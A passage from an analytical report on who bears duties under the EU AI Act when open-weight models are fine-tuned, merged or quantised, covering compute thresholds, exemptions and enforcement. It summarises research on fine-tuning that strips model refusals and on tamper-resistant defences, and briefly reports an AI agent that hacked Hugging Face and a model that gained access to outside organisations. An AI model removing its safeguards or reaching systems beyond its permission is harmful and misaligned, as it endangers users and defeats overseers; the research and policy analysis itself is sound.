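Quantisation is less likely to teach a model something new, because it involves no further training on new answers. Rounding could still turn some borderline refusals into answers. The large studies above don't measure this, so E has no figure to rely on. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists quantisation and merging among the changes that a developer's worst-case analysis should cover. E can easily check for changed refusals, since it has the model from before and after quantisation and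 can put the same questions to both versions.

### Can A make its safeguards last?

A could try to build safeguards that survive later modification. One approach, tamper-resistant training, aims to make later training weaken a model's safeguards less, for example by simulating an attack and training against it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five with built-in defences of this kind, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests. Under its most effective attack, every model scored at least 0.74 while losing no more than 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test. They also applied seven defences to three of the undefended models, and none withstood the full set of attacks.

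TAR, the published defence that did best against the worst attack, lowered the score by 0.12. It also cut the model's general-knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18, a loss few developers would accept.

Defences worked better against accidental damage. After harmless fine-tuning, an undefended Llama-3-8B averaged 0.35 and a version with a defence called CRL averaged 0.26. Another defence, Booster, reduced the harm caused by a deliberately weak attack on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 once the researchers tuned its settings. So A may be able to give a careless modifier some protection, though it can't yet stop a determined one.

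In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues instead filter hazardous material out of the data before the main training run, so that a modifier who removes the model's refusals can extract less of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites their models as resisting thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but warns that even an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Hossain and colleagues didn't test filtering, but they cite the same review's finding that defences often hold for thousands of steps in their inventors' tests and only several hundred in tests by outsiders.

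Only A can filter the original training data, because repeating the training run would be expensive for anyone downstream. Filtering also works only when the danger lies in specialised knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. It doesn't prevent a model from ranking job applicants unfairly, because that requires no specialised knowledge.

### What each party could have foreseen or tested

| Party | Could have foreseen | Could have tested |
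|---|---|---|
| A | That ordinary fine-tuning by others might weaken refusals | Trial fine-tunes and merges of its own, but not B's records |
| B and D | Weaker refusals, and bad habits picked up from their own data | A's model against their own, with the same questions |
| C | That a merge can carry over a fault from either parent | Both parents and the merged model |
| E | Small changes from rounding | C's file against the quantised one |
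| F | That nobody before it had job applicants in mind | Rankings of realistic applications |

Since 2023, none of the parties that change weights could reasonably say they couldn't have foreseen a loss of refusals. A basic check would also take B few resources compared with the training. If A's model complies with 1% of 288 harmful requests and B's with 11%, that is about 3 answers against 32, a difference too large to be due to chance. B would need a wider set of questions to catch emergent misalignment, and neither test would reveal a fault that depends on a trigger B doesn't know about.

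None of them has to run these tests before passing the model on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that a model that passed its evaluation can have descendants that would fail, and that no mechanism exists to evaluate those descendants before use. C might skip its test because B and D each published good scores, although those scores are weak evidence about the merged model.

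F knows more than anyone else about how the model is used, but less about the model itself. It can't inspect the weights on E's servers, but it can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age and compare the rankings. None of the experiments above included this test, and F couldn't predict its result even if it knew that the model always refused to help with weapons.

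## When does someone who modifies a model become its provider under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on their providers. A is a provider because it developed such a model and released it in the EU under its own name. It is less clear whether B, C, D and E are providers too, because the Act says little about people who modify someone else's model. Two of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) address the subject. Recital 97 accepts that people may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, and recital 109 limits the resulting duties to the modification. Neither specifies how big the change has to be. Section 3.2 of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines does, and very few modifiers reach the threshold it sets.

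### The test in the guidelines

Paragraph 60 covers anyone who changes a general-purpose model and is neither the original provider nor acting on its behalf. In paragraph 61, the European Commission says that not every such change should make the modifier a provider. It relies on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" meant to alter its performance, purpose or type.

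Paragraph 62 contains the actual test: a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. These are hard to measure, so paragraph 63 adds an indicative sign, based on the computation used in training:

C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

Under paragraph 64, modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a third of a fixed threshold instead. If the original model has systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other models it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², because 10²³ is roughly where the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose.

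The guidelines call the threshold "indicative", so a modifier could in principle become a provider below it or remain only a modifier above it. The European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines is more categorical, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, takes a middle position, stating that a modifier above the threshold will "generally" be the provider. The guidelines' wording should probably prevail because they are the more formal document.

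Some of the guidelines' own cross-references give the wrong paragraph numbers. They place the one-third criterion in paragraph 60 and the definition of training computation in paragraph 115, but in the July text these are in paragraphs 63 and 118.

The European Commission does not appear to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) since. In May 2026, the download page still listed only the July 2025 version. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mostly to give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, the amendments neither suspend nor defer the duties for general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial list of the 11 changes,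 includes nothing about those who modify models.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

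### How far below the line B, C and E are

The guidelines' annex estimates compute with the same rule of thumb as the invented chain, six operations per parameter per token. A used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for anyone modifying its model is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. B used 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 1/5,000 of the threshold.

B trained the same 8 billion parameters as A, so the test only requires comparing how many tokens each used. A used 15 trillion, so B would have to use more than 5 trillion, or about 600 tokens for every person on Earth. D is in the same position as B unless it had a similarly enormous amount of data.

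C averaged two files of weights, which takes about three operations per weight (two multiplications and an addition), or 24 billion in all. The threshold is ten trillion times higher. E's rounding takes similarly little compute. F doesn't change any weights, so section 3.2 doesn't apply to it, though the Act has separate rules for its hiring tool.

The AI Office's spring 2025 draft proposed a much lower threshold for modifiers of ordinary general-purpose models, fixed at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Someone modifying A's model would have reached it after training on about 63 billion tokens, one-eightieth of what the final text requires. B's compute would still have been about 60 times too low. A company that trained A's model on a large national newspaper archive might have been a provider under the draft, but almost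 certainly isn't under the final text.

Some real modifications exceed the threshold. A Cursor employee said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as Kimi K2.5's, which is nine times the threshold. Putting a model into an application counts as placing it on the market, so Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2 if it offers its editor in the EU. The Commission acknowledged in paragraph 67 that few modifications at the time might qualify, and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

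### What a modifier needs to know

The fallback thresholds are usually stricter than the main test because they are lower. If A keeps its token count secret and B can't estimate it, B's threshold falls from 2.4 × 10²³ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh as much. Training a general-purpose model usually takes at least 10²³ FLOP, and training one with systemic risk usually takes at least 10²⁵, so a third of the actual compute will rarely be lower than the fallback. A modifier therefore has a reason to find out how much compute the original model used, which is probably a good feature of the rule. But the modifier may be unable to, because A decides whether to publish that figure.

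The modifier also needs to know whether the original has systemic risk, because the two fallback thresholds differ by a factor of 100. Harvey's legal model shows how much can depend on this. The annex allows an estimate from hardware, multiplying the number of processors by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose Harvey's 150 GPUs ran for the full two months, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation (assumed figures):

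150 × 5.2 million seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10²³ FLOP

If Harvey didn't know the computation used to train Kimi K3 and couldn't estimate it, this amount of computation would be about a quarter of the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk and more than 20 times the threshold for modifying any other model. Harvey's safest course would be to ask Moonshot, which would presumably talk to a company of Harvey's size, but someone who downloads a merged model from an anonymous Hugging Face account has nobody obvious to ask.

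To place a model on the market, a modifier must also supply it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for the model. A hobbyist who merges models may therefore have none of these duties, however many people download the result.

### Fine-tuning through a company's interface

B downloaded A's weights, so B clearly made the change. It is less obvious who modifies a closed model when a customer uploads training data and the model company runs the training on its own computers. The Commission says in a footnote to paragraph 60 that it would decide case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

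If B had sent its support records to a company that kept the altered weights, the company would therefore arguably be the modifier. The altered model would then belong to the lifecycle of the company's own model, and the one-third test wouldn't apply. This is partly reasonable because the company can inspect the data, test the altered model and switch it off. But B would have chosen the data and the purpose, and the company might know little about either.

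Hosting firms make it even harder to identify the modifier. Cursor had access to Kimi through Fireworks, which isn't the original developer. When a customer fine-tunes an open-weight model on such a service, the customer may choose every example and setting while the host stores the weights. The footnote gives a factor to consider but doesn't specify who counts as the modifier when there is a developer, a host and a customer. If the customer can download the fine-tuned weights and take them elsewhere, it seems more natural to treat the customer as the modifier.

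### Which model is "the original"?

The formula compares a modification with "the original model". The meaning of that phrase is clear when only one company modifies the model, but the Commission doesn't define it for cases where several companies do so in turn. Suppose two unrelated companies train A's model further, one after the other, and each uses 20% as much computation as A did.

| Way of counting | Second company's computation | Threshold | Provider? |
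|---|---|---|---|
| Original is A's model | 1.44 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | No |
| Original is the first company's model | 1.44 × 10²³ | 2.88 × 10²³ | No |
| Both changes counted together against A's model | 2.88 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | Yes |
| A's computation unknown | 1.44 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes |

The final model has had 40% more training than A gave it, but on either of the first two readings A is the only provider and is responsible only for its own version, so no provider is responsible for the final model. Adding the two changes together would make the second company a provider, but section 3.2 contains no rule for doing this, and the company would take on duties because of work it didn't do and may not know about. The last row is the strangest case, since both companies become providers because A didn't publish a number.

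Of the first two readings, treating A's model as the original fits the structure of the guidelines better. If the first company changed the model too little to become a provider, it is odd to treat its version as a new original with a higher threshold. But treating A's model as the original requires the second company to trace the model back to A, and many derived models have no reliable record of which models they came from.

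Successive changes could also push a model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without anyone being responsible. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the cumulative total is 1.15 × 10²⁵, because the annex counts the computation behind inherited weights. But the modifier has added only 28% of the original computation. This can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

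The spring draft would have covered this case. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* describes a rule that made a modifier responsible if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the combined training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The published Section 3.2 has no such rule. The Commission could still argue that moving a model over that threshold is a significant change in systemic risk, which would satisfy paragraph 62 regardless of the indicative sign.

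### Counting a merge

Paragraph 121 of the annex appears to cover C's case. It states that when someone creates a model by merging weights, the computation used to train those weights counts towards the merged model's cumulative total. C's model would then have a total of at least 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, although C performed almost none of that computation.

The cumulative total is used to decide whether a model has systemic risk. Whether C is a provider depends on the computation used for the *modification*, which paragraph 121 doesn't cover. If it did, C could treat D's model as the original and B's weights, including all of A's training, as the modification. The modification would then be about as large as the original, three times the threshold, and everyone who averaged two models on a laptop would become a provider. That can't be what the Commission meant by exceptional circumstances. Counting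 only what B added to A's model gives 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which again puts C far below the threshold.

When both parents of a merge descend from one base, the annex doesn't specify whether the base's computation counts once or twice toward the cumulative total. This makes no difference for C, since even twice A's figure is 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. But if the base was trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a merge of two of its fine-tunes would exceed the threshold only if the base's computation were counted twice. Counting it once is surely right, because nobody performed the computation a second time.

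### A small change that removes the safeguards

The test works worst when a modification takes little compute but greatly affects safety. Cao and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B comply with most harmful requests by retraining it on a small set of harmless examples, usually 1,600. If each example had 1,000 tokens and the model saw it once, the training took about 7.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The threshold for a model like A's is three million times higher.

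Removing refusals from A's model probably doesn't meet the general test in paragraph 62. It doesn't make the model more general, and it doesn't clearly add a capability, since the model already had the knowledge. That leaves systemic risk, which the Act defines as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and A's model isn't one of them. On this reading, B could deliberately remove every refusal without becoming a provider.

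The arguments are more evenly balanced for a model that does have systemic risk. Removing its safeguards could clearly increase the danger, and paragraph 62 lists systemic risk separately from capabilities, which suggests that the Commission wanted to cover such a change even if the model can't do anything new. But paragraph 40 bars a provider from escaping the systemic-risk rules by pointing to its safeguards, on the grounds that the model "still poses systemic risks". A modifier might therefore argue that removing safeguards doesn't increase the risk, since having them doesn't reduce it for the purpose of classification.

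That reply seems unconvincing, because classification decides whether a model needs safeguards, and installing them shouldn't end the duty to have them. Safeguards are relevant to the separate question of whether a later change has made the model more dangerous. Even so, a modifier who reads only the FAQ will conclude that a change that uses little compute can never make them a provider.

### What the new provider owes

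A modifier that crosses the line for an ordinary general-purpose model takes on limited duties. Following recital 109, paragraph 68 confines them to the change:

- Its technical documentation, and its information for companies that build on the model, need only describe the modification.
- Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the data it added.
- If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there.

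If B somehow crossed the threshold but published its model under a qualifying free licence, without charging for it, it would need only two items from this list: the copyright policy and the summary for its own data. Neither requires B to check whether the model still refuses any requests.

A modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model has much heavier duties than other modifiers. Under paragraphs 70 and 71, it has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, and the open-source exemptions don't apply. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, stating the amount of computation to two significant figures and explaining the estimate. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It can argue that its version isn't among the most advanced models, for instance because retraining made it much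 narrower, but it bears the burden of proof.

If the original model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company that modifies it using 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has none of these duties under the indicative test, while a company that uses 10.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP has all of them. The two modified models could be practically indistinguishable.

Composer 2 could exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold even if Kimi K2.5 doesn't. If the base model accounted for a quarter of the total training compute, Composer 2's cumulative compute is four times that of Kimi K2.5, and it exceeds the threshold if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

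### Why the Commission chose computation

The Commission's case rests largely on who has to apply the rule. *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, in The Stack, quotes a Commission spokesperson who said that many European companies modify existing models rather than build their own, and that a company making a small change should not be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations. With millions of models on Hugging Face, many uploaders would ignore a test that they had to hire an expert to run, whereas a modifier can estimate computation from two numbers it already has.

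Paragraph 65 gives reasons for imposing duties after a change of this size. The Commission expects this much training to change the model in ways that authorities and downstream companies would want to know about. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of new data, which makes a copyright policy and a data summary worthwhile. For systemic-risk models, it adds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

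This last argument implies that the original provider should anticipate small changes and the modifier should be responsible for large ones. That is sensible up to a point, but A can't foresee what effect B's particular records will have. And if A's model has no systemic risk, these guidelines don't require A to assess such risks.

Paragraph 66 explains that the threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would apply sooner to people who modify large models than to people who modify small ones. But a relative threshold has its own bias. For a full retraining, it amounts to a third of the original model's training tokens, so someone who modifies a model trained on more tokens can use more data before becoming its provider. Two of the annex's examples show this. A model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion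 tokens has a threshold of 4 trillion tokens, while a model with only 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens has a threshold of 12 trillion, three times as high.

### Staying below the line

Companies can also plan around any simple threshold. A company planning to use 35% of the original computation can stop at 32%, or choose a base model whose developer used more computation. Two companies can split the work. Hiring a contractor wouldn't help, because a company that has a model developed for it and markets it under its own name is still the provider, but the rule is harder to apply to two firms that cooperate loosely.

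The rules for counting compute also give modifiers some leeway. The annex allows estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a modifier of A's model could report 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 2.6 × 10²³, which is above the threshold. Compute used in failed experiments doesn't count if the final model draws only on the lessons from them.

Distillation avoids the comparison with the original. A company that trains a new student model on A's answers has arguably made its own model, and under the annex, the teacher's training computation does not count toward the student's total. A student with 8 billion parameters could be trained on about 2 trillion tokens before reaching 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission would usually call it general-purpose.

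Companies that modify an ordinary model have little reason to stay below the threshold deliberately, because they would avoid only some paperwork about the modification, and few would accept a worse product for that. With a systemic-risk model they would avoid all the safety duties, so they have a real incentive. But the height of the threshold is probably a bigger weakness than deliberate avoidance. B is fine-tuning a model in the usual way, without trying to escape the Act, and would have to do 5,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold.

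### Measuring the change in behaviour

The Joint Research Centre's 2025 external study explores a behavioural test that would compare the original and modified models' capabilities or their individual answers. The Commission has left open the option of moving toward such a test. It calls computation an "imperfect proxy" in paragraph 16, promises to keep looking for other criteria, and mentions benchmarks as a possible way to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

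The two kinds of comparison can give very different results. Suppose A's and B's models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Their scores are the same, but B's model might fail 200 questions that A's got right and correctly answer 200 that A's got wrong, so the two would differ on 40% of the questions. Comparing individual answers detects this, though it also picks up differences that no user would care about.

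A behavioural test suits the invented chain much better than counting FLOP. C and E can run it even though they did no training, and a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses harmful requests would fail it, provided the questions include such requests. B has both models and could compare them on a few hundred questions in an afternoon.

Choosing the questions is harder. A capability benchmark might miss both lost refusals and increased discrimination, and no practical set of questions would find a fault that depends on an unknown trigger. Results also vary by chance. In tests by Cao and colleagues, changing only the random seed moved compliance by up to 26 points. If the legal limit were 10 points, the seed alone might determine whether B became a provider. B could then train several versions and publish one that stayed within the limit.

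Somebody would still have to decide how much change is significant, and that threshold is no easier to derive from first principles than one third. They would also have to decide which model to compare against. E's quantised file may behave almost exactly like C's merge, and C's merge may be fairly close to B's model, while E's file behaves very differently from the model that A tested. If each party compares its model only with the one it downloaded, every change could fall below the threshold.

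## What does the original developer still owe once the weights are public?

B, C, D and E are probably not providers, so A is the only party in the chain with duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A keeps those duties after it publishes the weights, but with the right licence it has only two main ones, and neither is about safety.

### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the text as amended to July 2026, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties:

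- It must write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and show this to the authorities on request.
- It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who opt out of data mining.
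- It must publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

These are mostly documentation duties. Article 53 doesn't set a minimum safety result that a model must achieve. If A's tests found that its model complied with half of all harmful requests, A could meet the documentation duty by recording that accurately.

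Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of systemic-risk models have four more duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it themselves; assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. These duties apply whether the provider supplies the model alone or inside a product, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of recital 114.

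The European Commission wants developers to assess risk continuously, and more thoroughly at intervals and before key decisions about the model. Publishing the weights is surely one of those decisions, since the developer can't reverse it.

### What the open-source exemption removes

A can avoid the first two duties in Article 53, and the duty to appoint a representative, by releasing its model as open source. To qualify, A must use a free and open-source licence, charge nothing for access, and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary, because open weights reveal little about the training data.

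The European Commission justifies the exemption partly by the benefits of open models for research and innovation, and partly by their transparency. The transparency argument is only half right because, although anyone can test A's weights, they don't show which tests A ran or what it found. The condition on usage information fills some of this gap. A must at least describe the model's capabilities and limitations and how to integrate it, so uploading weights with an empty model card doesn't qualify for the exemption.

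Many licences that people casually call "open" don't qualify either.

| Licence term or business practice | Exemption |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Kept |
| Derived models must carry the same or comparable terms | Kept |
| Research or non-commercial use only | Lost |
| No redistribution | Lost |
| Extra licence needed above a certain number of users | Lost |
| Proportionate ban on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights | Kept |
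| Model available only on the developer's own paid or ad-funded site | Lost |
| Optional paid support or premium version | Kept |

The French company Mistral published Mistral Large 2 in 2024 under a research licence, which would disqualify it from the exemption. It published Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, which meets the licence condition.

The permitted ban on risky uses could affect F. A could probably forbid ranking job applicants without human review, on the grounds that this threatens fundamental rights, and require derived models to carry the same term. But the ban would reach F only if B, C and E all passed it on, and modifiers often change the licence.

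A developer can also lose the exemption by collecting personal data from people who download the model. The Commission treats this like charging a price, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing from it commercially. So A could perhaps ask for an email address to send warnings about faults, but not if it also sent advertisements. This exception seems worth using, because otherwise A would not know who has its model.

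Article 53 explicitly excludes systemic-risk models from the exemption, and the exemption doesn't remove any of the duties in Article 55. A company that publishes the weights of such a model therefore has all the duties of a company that keeps its model closed. This makes sense, because being able to inspect a dangerous model doesn't make it less dangerous, and the developer can't withdraw the model once its weights are public.

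The number of open models this affects depends on the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the European Commission says is under review. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Raising it would remove the only safety duties that some open-weight developers have under these articles.

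### When the model reaches the EU inside someone else's product

A developer can become a provider without offering its model in the EU. Suppose a company in Singapore gave its weights only to a customer in Japan, and the customer built the model into an app and sold the app in the EU. The European Commission would treat the model as being on the EU market and the Singapore company as its provider. The customer would have separate duties for the app.

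The original developer can avoid being the model's provider in the EU by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover products meant for the EU as well as the model. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider. A public upload that people in the EU can download counts as placing the model on the market, so an open-weight developer that wants to avoid this role needs the exclusion from the start.

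Some developers have used their licences to restrict use in the EU. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from 2024, doesn't apply in the EU at all, which is a clear exclusion. Meta's terms for Llama 4 (2025) are narrower. They withhold the rights to its multimodal models from EU residents and EU-based companies, but exempt end users of products that contain the models. An American company could therefore put Llama 4 in an app and sell it to Europeans with Meta's permission, so Meta probably hasn't excluded the EU in the Commission's sense.

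An exclusion works badly in a chain like A to F. If A excluded the EU and F sold its hiring tool there, F could become the provider of a model it has never had a copy of. It would have to summarise 15 trillion tokens of training data that only A has seen. F might not even know about the exclusion, since B or C could have replaced A's licence with a more permissive one. The guidelines don't explain what happens then. The Commission reasonably wants every model used in the EU to have a provider, but this rule can give that role to the party least able to carry it out.

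### Are small modifications still the original developer's concern?

The Commission set the one-third threshold partly because it believes the original provider can't foresee how larger changes will affect systemic risk. This may imply that the original provider can foresee smaller changes and must deal with them, but that is an inference the Commission doesn't state. It would matter only if the original provider's model is one with systemic risk.

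The wording of the EU AI Act gives some support to the view that developers remain responsible for some risks after others modify their models. Article 55 covers risks from the *use* of a model, and the definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" that can spread along the value chain. Under *Recital 110*, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life and depend partly on conditions of misuse, the release strategy and the potential to remove guardrails. It would be strange to expect developers to consider whether someone could remove the guardrails but excuse them when someone does.

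There is also a practical argument for requiring the original developer to consider that others may remove a model's refusals. Removing them takes too little computation for whoever does it to count as a provider, so if the original developer doesn't have to consider such changes, no provider does, even though they are the easiest to predict.

Even if the original developer can't foresee large changes to its model, it doesn't follow that it can foresee small ones. The Commission's lifecycle rule also excludes changes made by people unconnected to the developer, and the developer can't predict what their particular data will do to the model.

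The most defensible reading is probably that the provider of a systemic-risk model must prepare for kinds of modification, but isn't responsible for each modified model. The provider knows that strangers will fine-tune its weights and that many will weaken the model's refusals, so it can test the effects of such changes and decide whether the weights are safe enough to publish. It can't be expected to find and test 100,000 derivatives.

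The European Union's July 2026 amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. The ban covers systems intended to generate such material and systems that foreseeably generate it and lack reasonable safeguards. Under Recital 12, providers should consider foreseeable ways around those safeguards "without significant technical modification". That clearly includes jailbreak prompts. It arguably excludes fine-tuning the safeguards away, but the recital doesn't define the phrase, and an hour of fine-tuning with a public tool may not seem very significant.

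If someone defeats the safeguards, the corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases. Lawmakers evidently accepted that a developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer. But this ban concerns AI systems, so it is only a parallel for the rules on AI models.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter (2025) applies only to systemic-risk models. Companies that sign agree to make their safeguards withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. Their evaluators should try to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker would. When the companies identify sources of risk, they must consider how easily someone could remove the guardrails. Their duty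 to protect the weights from theft ends once they publish them.

The robustness measure is hard to satisfy for an open model. None of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood their full set of attacks, so refusal training alone can't be enough if the model would be dangerous without it. The developer would need to show that the model is acceptably safe with its refusals removed, for instance because it never learned the hazardous material. Otherwise, it seems the developer shouldn't publish the weights.

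Companies don't have to sign the Code. Meta declined in July 2025, as PPC Land reported, while Mistral, OpenAI and Google signed. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that doesn't sign must explain how it complies by other means, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's. It may also get more requests for information, including about modifications to its models. For companies that sign, the Commission will mostly check whether they follow the Code, and may reduce a fine because of it.

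### What developers do before release

OpenAI tested deliberately modified versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it on 5 August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the model as a well-equipped attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a system set up for the purpose.

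The modified versions still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The AI Act probably didn't require this test. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs. With a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation (an assumed figure), that is:

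2.1 million × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is under a third of the systemic-risk threshold, although OpenAI may have used other computation that counts towards it.

This is a good test of the worst a malicious expert could do, but it covers little of what could go wrong between A and F. It doesn't measure how much training on ordinary support records weakens refusals, or whether a merged model ranks job applicants fairly. The result also applies only to one model from 2025, so a more capable successor would need its own test.

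The Chinese company DeepSeek took a different approach with its open-weight model R1, leaving much of the protection to whoever hosts it. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning could compromise the safety protections of a public model. They rate R1's own safety as moderate, and better when combined with DeepSeek's risk control system, a separate filter around the model. That filter isn't in the weights, so someone who downloads R1 gets only the moderate level of safety unless they build a filter themselves.

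### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission has mainly used the first power so far. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that more than 30 providers received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission hasn't published the full list. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of requests, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The second set is aimed especially at companies that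 skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or hadn't published a training summary. Open-source developers owe that summary too, so this set could easily include some of them.

The best-known cases concern closed developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes the AI Office's requests about an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. The Office made these requests after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies, partly because, according to Huxiu, its duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI's model was still in internal testing.

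An open-weight model is undoubtedly on the market, but the developer no longer controls the copies. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German news report, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. But an order to A wouldn't remove C's merge or stop E's service. None of these accounts reports a fine or a recall, or a request about a particular open-weight model.

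Integrators can also start a case themselves. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office has opened a complaints channel for downstream companies that think a model provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. This would help F only if a provider were at fault. F could complain that A had no training summary, but not that C had skipped a safety test, because those articles did not require C to run one.

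The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This extension covers Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta published in 2024 and which researchers still fine-tune and merge, but not gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released three days too late. The Commission also won't require developers to retrain these older models or remove what the models learned where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome.

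The AI Office may struggle to examine many models closely. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of both the pace and the resourcing of enforcement. A staff of that size can question a few dozen original developers, but could not check even a small share of the models others have derived from theirs.

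## Who answers when a modified model goes into a high-risk product or causes damage?

The AI Act regulates finished systems separately from the models inside them, and it requires much more safety work for high-risk systems than for ordinary models. F's tool ranks job applicants, and the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. From 2 December 2027, F will have to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, test its accuracy, document it, make human oversight possible and assess it against all these requirements before selling it. A separate law on defective products determines who pays compensation if the tool injures someone, and it can apply to parties that the AI Act does not regulate.

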